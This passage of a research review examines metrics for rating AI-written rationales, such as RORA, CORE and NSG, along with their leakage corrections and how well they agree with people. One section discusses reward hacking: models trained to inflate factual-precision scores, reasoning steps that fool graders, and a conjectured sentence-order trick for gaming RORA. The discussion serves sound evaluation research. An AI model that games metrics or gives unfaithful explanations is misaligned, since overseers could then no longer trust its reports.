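RORA ranks the models in the same order as people do, but so do RQ and the stripped-down version, neither of which corrects for leakage. The models differ so much in ability that even a crude score can rank them, though LAS reverses the top two and REV puts Flan-T5 first. Jiang and colleagues argue that RORA matches the human ratings more closely and in finer detail, but the averages hardly support this. Across the four models, the correlation with the human means is 0.99 for RORA and 0.98 for both RQ and the stripped-down version, a negligible difference with only four points.

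Scoring individual rationales is harder. RORA's Pearson correlation with the human ratings is 0.36, against 0.05 for REV. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ratings, which is too weak for judging a single rationale, though it could be useful for averages over hundreds. The paper does not state whether the figure pools all four models. If it does, part of the correlation reflects the gap between strong and weak models, and RORA may be worse than the figure suggests at telling a good GPT-4 rationale from a poor one.

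Chen and colleagues found that REV agrees with people, but they compared averages on ECQA, where REV also performs well in the RORA tests. REV's 0.05 therefore does not contradict their finding. The new result is that REV fails on StrategyQA, even on averages.

The comparison of individual rationales includes only RORA and REV. The stripped-down version would have been the most useful addition, because it differs from RORA only in the correction. If it had also reached about 0.36, the correction would have added nothing to the agreement with people. The synthetic rationales show that the correction works on planted leaks, but no published result shows that it brings scores for model-written rationales closer to human judgment.

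The annotators' instructions also limit what the agreement can show. Annotators were told to look for information beyond a restatement, and not to use their own knowledge to judge whether the answer was true. Their ratings therefore measure the same quality that RORA targets, so they are a fair test of whether RORA achieves its aim, but not of whether readers would call its top-scoring rationales good explanations overall.

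Noise in the ratings may have lowered the correlation. Annotators earned five cents per rationale, which the paper estimates at about $10 an hour, so each judgment took roughly 18 seconds. Jiang and colleagues required a qualification test and averaged three ratings, but they do not report how well the annotators agreed. Agreement on such questions can be very low. In *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control* (Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov, 2024), five annotators rated rationales about hate speech for qualities including coherence and informativeness. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hate speech is an unusually subjective topic, so the StrategyQA ratings were probably more consistent.

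RORA's correction lowers the scores of the four models' rationales by 35% to 44%, but those of the gold rationales by only 5%. Model-written rationales probably state their conclusions more often, as GPT-4's did about the Great Wall, although the correction may also remove some of their real reasoning. Even after the correction, GPT-4's rationales score 0.283, more than twice the 0.115 of the human-written gold rationales. The gold rationales are bare lists of facts, and Jiang and colleagues note that an easy-to-follow line of reasoning seems to raise the score. The annotators did not rate the gold rationales, so this result cannot be compared with human judgment.

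### How much depends on the settings

RORA's scores depend heavily on the evaluator. In a second version, Jiang and colleagues replaced T5-base with DeBERTaV3-large, a larger language model that they trained as a classifier. They also lowered the threshold for marking words from 0.01 to 0.005.

| Evaluator | Gold | Gold plus leak | Vacuous | Leaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
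| DeBERTaV3-large | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.026 | 0.024 |

The same gold rationales now score more than three times as high, and the ratio of gold to leaky scores rises from 3 to 16. A more capable evaluator can presumably do more with a list of facts. This fits the theory, because V-information is relative to a class of models. But it means a RORA score is meaningless unless the evaluator is named, and scores from different evaluators are not comparable. The ranking of the four language models stays the same.

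Jiang and colleagues used the DeBERTa version to test the two main settings on StrategyQA. They first varied the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, from 1 to 1,000. As $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 20, the scores for gold and gold-plus-leak converge, and both stay above those for the vacuous and leaky types. Above 100, all the scores fall towards zero because the evaluator starts to ignore useful features as well. The main experiments used a weight of 10, which is within the range that works.

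They also tried five thresholds for marking words, from 0.001 to 0.1. At 0.1, the detector marks too few words, and vacuous rationales still get positive scores. Those scores drop to about zero as the threshold falls to 0.01, and the gold-plus-leak score goes from above the gold score to slightly below it. The ranking of the four language models stays the same at every threshold.

RORA thus works across a fairly wide range of settings, at least on this dataset, but someone applying it to new data would not know that range in advance. Jiang and colleagues chose their thresholds by inspecting a small sample of marked training rationales. It would be safer to make leaky and vacuous versions of the new dataset and confirm that they score near zero.

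*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recommends a similar control, along with several different evaluators and enough repeated runs to report statistical significance. The RORA experiments include leaky controls and two evaluators, but the tables give one value per cell with no margin of error. With 229 test questions, the difference between 0.115 and 0.119 could easily be due to chance, though the large drops in the leaky scores are much less likely to be.

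### Use since publication

The four models whose rationales Jiang and colleagues scored all date from 2023 or earlier. No later study appears to have repeated the original tests or run RORA on rationales from newer models. Hsu and colleagues considered LAS, REV and RORA for their work on readability but used none of them. They objected that these scores need training on data with a particular structure, which did not suit their task, and reported problems reproducing them. The specific problems they describe concern LAS, whose software libraries are out of date, and REV, so they are not evidence that RORA's results fail to replicate.

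RORA is laborious to run. The code that Jiang and colleagues published has eleven steps and trains four models, three of them separately for each type of rationale.

Many researchers now ask a large language model for a rating instead. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), a paper on detecting misinformation, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters rates from 1 to 5 how much new knowledge a rationale adds to the claim it discusses. This needs no training, but such ratings can be lenient. For *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025), GPT-4o judged whether the reasoning in 360 generated rationales helped in reaching the correct answer. It rated only one unhelpful, and a human check overturned that rating. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) compared four automatic scores with human ratings of explanations from 13 models. The Acceptability score, which comes from a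 trained T5 model with 11 billion parameters, agreed with the human ratings better than the three other scores based on language models.

Scores based on probability gains also remain in use. *Chart-RVR* (2025), a study of reasoning about charts, measures how much a rationale raises the log-probability that a large vision-language model assigns to the right answer. This is essentially RORA's formula without its three stages, so a rationale can score highly just by stating the answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) does check for leaks. It uses text-matching rules or a language model to detect whether the part of a reasoning trace given to a model already contains the answer, and if so, removes the points the trace earned. This method is much simpler than RORA, but a trace that gives good reasons and then states the answer loses credit for both.

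## What a high score says about a model's explanation

A high RORA score indicates that a rationale helps an evaluator predict a dataset's answer in some way other than restating it. The rationale could still be false, and it may not describe how any model reached the answer. Jiang and colleagues claim to measure only informativeness. They acknowledge that a good rationale should also be factual and consistent, and that RORA does not directly address either quality.

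### Informative, true and faithful

In the RORA paper's Great Wall example, the rationale puts the wall's length at 1,948 km and concludes that the wall could connect the Dodgers to the White Sox. In fact the wall is several times longer than that. Los Angeles and Chicago are also about 2,800 km apart, so a wall of the stated length would not reach, and the figure supports the opposite answer. (The paper prints the same text for GPT-4 and for Flan-T5, so it is unclear which model wrote it.)

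RORA doesn't check rationales for factual errors, because its evaluator learns only how rationales relate to labels. A false statement lowers the score only if it reduces the evaluator's confidence in the right label. An invented claim that Chuck Norris has ridden a horse to work since 1970 would probably count as a good reason for the label "True".

A high RORA score does not establish that a rationale is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. The four language models in the RORA tests were justifying answers they had been given, so their rationales cannot show how they would have reached an answer themselves. Scoring the rationales against each model's own answers would not solve this, because the score would measure how much a rationale reveals about the answer, and a convincing argument made up afterwards could reveal as much as an accurate account.

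An accurate explanation could even score worse than a made-up one. Suppose a model answers True when asked whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, because most questions about celebrities in its training data had that answer. An explanation that gave this reason would provide the evaluator with little useful information about the question, while a made-up argument about the size of horses would help much more.

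### Training a model to score well

In the RORA tests, the leaks were either already in the rationales or came from a fixed sentence that the researchers added. Nobody had trained a model to raise its RORA score. Such training would be a harder test, because it favours any text that raises the score, including text that exploits a flaw in the metric.

Hase and colleagues tried this kind of training in 2020, with a penalty for leakage. They set up a game between a model that answers questions and explains its answers, and a simulator that tries to predict those answers. In one version, the explaining model received this reward:

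$$r = \alpha\, p(\hat y \mid x, \hat e) - (1-\alpha)\, p(\hat y \mid \hat e)$$

The first term is the probability the simulator gives the model's answer $\hat y$ when it has both the question $x$ and the explanation $\hat e$. The second is the probability when it has only the explanation. $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, an explanation that just restates the answer and gives 0.99 in both cases scores 0. One that gives 0.90 with the question and 0.40 without it scores 0.25. A reason specific enough to determine the answer by itself also scores 0, so the penalty discourages some good explanations too.

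This version used reinforcement learning, and its training was unstable. A second version used logarithms of the probabilities and approximate gradients, and it reduced leakage from 85.58% to 75.21% for one model on CoS-E. LAS improved in three of the four comparisons, but the only statistically significant change was a rise from −15.83 to −10.08 percentage points on e-SNLI. That score is still negative, so the explanations still hurt the simulator's predictions on average. Hase and colleagues also warn that two models trained together may start to use language in ways that work for them but not for people.

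Human approval is not an obvious substitute for an automatic reward, because the crowdworkers in the same study preferred leaking explanations. On average, they rated these 2.58 out of 5 on CoS-E, against 2.44 for the others, and 3.21 against 3.02 on e-SNLI. These differences are small, but training can exploit them if they are consistent.

*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a later paper, deals with the same weakness in factual precision, the share of a text's claims that a checker can verify. Four of the six RORA authors, including Khashabi, also worked on *CORE*. A biography can get a perfect score while saying little, for example by repeating ten times that Joe Biden is a human. To show how easily a model can exploit this, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and the much weaker GPT-2 on biographies full of trivial or repeated claims, then scored the models' own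 biographies with FActScore, a widely used measure of factual precision.

| Model and type of biography | Factual precision | With CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2's trivial biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. GPT-2 did badly at repetition, perhaps because a model can repeat a fact about a person only if it has learned at least one.

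CORE selects the claims to check. It never selects two claims if one of them implies the other, which removes repetition. It also gives each claim a weight based on how surprising it is to someone who knows only truisms, such as that the person exists:

$$w(c) = \min_{h \in \mathcal H}\big(-\log p(c \mid h)\big)$$

Here $c$ is a claim, $\mathcal H$ is the list of truisms, and a language model estimates the probability $p$. A claim with a probability of 0.99 given some truism has a weight of at most 0.01. A claim has a weight of at least 3.0 if no truism raises its probability above 0.05. CORE picks the set of compatible claims with the greatest total weight and leaves out claims that follow from the truisms.

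RORA and CORE take a similar approach, in that both discount information they treat as trivial and give credit only for the rest. CORE has faced a somewhat harder test, since Jiang, Zhang and colleagues trained models to write text that inflates the original score. But the models learned by imitating bad examples and were not rewarded for raising the CORE-adjusted score. The researchers acknowledge that CORE may not stop every form of manipulation.

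RORA probably has at least one weakness that such training could exploit. On true-or-false questions, its leak detector averages vectors for words and short phrases, so the order of sentences barely affects its output. A model could learn to list its facts in one order when the answer is True and in the reverse order when it is False. The detector would find nothing to mark, and the refilling step would leave the order unchanged. The evaluator, a T5 model that takes order into account, could then learn to predict the answer from the order. This is a conjecture, because Jiang and colleagues did not train any model against RORA.

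More recent training methods include their own checks for leakage. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains one model to rewrite questions so that a second model can answer them. The first model receives a reward when the answer is right, minus a penalty if the rewritten question reveals the answer. To detect this, a third model computes the perplexity of the correct answer (how surprising its words are) before and after the rewriting, and the penalty applies if perplexity drops by more than a set proportion. This should catch a question that contains the answer, but an unusually clear question also makes its answer more predictable, so a strict threshold would penalize good rewriting.

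Grading each step of the reasoning does not remove the problem either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that learned to write "convincing but disconnected" steps. The grading model rated the steps as sound, but the final answer did not depend on them.

### Predicting answers to other questions

One way to make restating the answer useless is to ask the evaluator about a different question. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they cannot, its explanation has misled the reader about how it answers questions, even though the explanation fitted the first answer.

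Chen, Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way. GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork, for religious reasons, but it also said pork belly is not hard to find there. When an explanation implied an answer to a new yes-or-no question, the model gave that answer only about 80% of the time. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, this rate fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can expose an explanation that has nothing to do with the model's choice. The rate did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, which is another reason to doubt that training on human approval would make explanations more faithful.

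This measure lacks a baseline, because a reader might have predicted many of the answers without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add one. A predictor, which is another language model, receives a question, the first model's answer to it, and a similar second question. It predicts the first model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation of the first answer and once with it. The score, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the improvement in accuracy as a share of the largest possible improvement:

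$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, NSG is 0.06/0.20, or 0.30, which means the explanations remove 30% of the predictor's errors. A negative score means they make predictions worse.

The predictor has the original answer in both conditions, so an explanation that merely repeats it should add nothing. This design suggests that NSG does not need an equivalent of RORA's detection and refilling.

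The choice of second question matters a great deal. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation is that the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. To predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, we would also need to know what weight it would give for the bill. Mayne and colleagues avoid such cases by using real records that differ in at most two features. Two heart patients, for example, might have identical profiles except for age. If the model's diagnosis differs between them, a faithful explanation should have mentioned age.

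They tested 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. For every model, explanations raised the average accuracy of five predictors, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across models. It also varied widely by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

Some of the remaining error arises because models sometimes give different answers to the same question, whatever the quality of their explanations. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this inconsistency limits NSG to 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. Both models scored about 35%.

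Some explanations made predictions worse. For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors got the second answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both cases. The explanation could have received a high score if only the first question counted, because the stated principle fits the first answer.

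NSG comes closer to measuring faithfulness than RORA does, but a high score does not guarantee that the model has reported its own reasoning, because a plausible argument from any source might help the predictor. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. They take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is small, though. In the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Across the families, the replacements provided about 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what NSG measures seems to be reasoning that capable models share.

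A study of reading comprehension supports the same conclusion. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked three small open models questions about Wikipedia passages, then had GPT-5-mini predict their answers to other questions about the same passages. Giving GPT-5-mini the step-by-step reasoning a model wrote before its first answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations written after the answer added only 3 to 4.5. But Llama's reasoning also helped predict the other two models' answers, with an average gain of 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from information about the passage and the task, not about Llama in particular.

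The study also shows how leakage can return if the two questions are too similar. In one printed example, according to the reasoning, the passage does not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine. The second question is when that office was founded. The reasoning almost reveals that the model will decline to answer, and GPT-5-mini accordingly changed its prediction from a date to no answer. It is unclear how much of the overall gain comes from such cases.

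It is also unclear how far these gains extend to people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to variations on StrategyQA questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that chance could explain in a sample of 700 predictions. Their average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Language models gained much more from the explanations than people, by roughly 15 points on average for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. On the items that people also judged, a language model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. A gain measured automatically is therefore weak evidence that people would understand the model better.

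The results also varied with how the researchers changed the questions. When they added background facts to a question, human accuracy rose from 76% without explanations to 82% with them. On questions rewritten by GPT-3.5, it fell from 56% to 54%. Step-by-step reasoning had no clear advantage over explanations written after the answer in this study, unlike in the one on reading comprehension. This may be because reasoning about a passage often covers the same material as other questions on that passage.

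### Answers inside reasoning traces

Current reasoning models often write hundreds or thousands of words before they answer, and the correct answer may appear long before the end. A test that gives all of this text to another model could be measuring little more than whether that model can copy the answer.

For *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito collected about 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 models on mathematics, science and logic problems. They cut each trace off at many points and had two much smaller models continue from there. Their main measure is the small models' average accuracy across the cut-off points. The most accurate of the 12 models, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems itself but ranked eleventh for how much its traces helped the small models.

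When they left out every part that already contained the correct answer, the new rankings correlated with the original ones at 0.839 on average, with individual correlations from 0.608 to 0.923. Early answers therefore do not explain most of the differences between models. But a rank correlation does not show how much of the benefit remained, since every model's score could have fallen sharply without changing the order.

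In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined more directly when a trace becomes useful. They divided traces from three stronger models into ten parts and gave four weaker models progressively more of each trace. The weaker models had to answer immediately in one condition and could continue the reasoning first in the other.

On AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, the two conditions gave almost opposite results. When the weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only once the answer had appeared in the trace. When they could continue reasoning, 88.11% came before that point. The same partial trace can therefore look useless or helpful, depending on whether the model reading it can reason further. The exact percentages are less certain, because the check counts any standalone appearance of the right number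 as a leak, so a coincidental match in an early calculation would make the answer seem to leak too soon.

Results differed in other subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that draws heavily on knowledge, 64.4% of the first correct immediate answers came before the trace had revealed the answer, probably because the weaker models already knew some of the material. On ZebraLogic, where each answer is a table of facts, the figure was 40.1%. But by the time they first gave a correct immediate answer, the weaker models had received an average of 82.8% of the table's entries, so a check for the complete answer would have missed most of the leakage. When they could continue reasoning, they needed only 37.7% of the entries. Cheng and colleagues caution that these results don't show that the traces faithfully describe how the stronger models reached their answers.

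RORA's evaluator, like the weaker models that had to answer immediately, outputs a label without writing any reasoning of its own. It may therefore undervalue a rationale that gives a reader a good start but leaves out the last steps.
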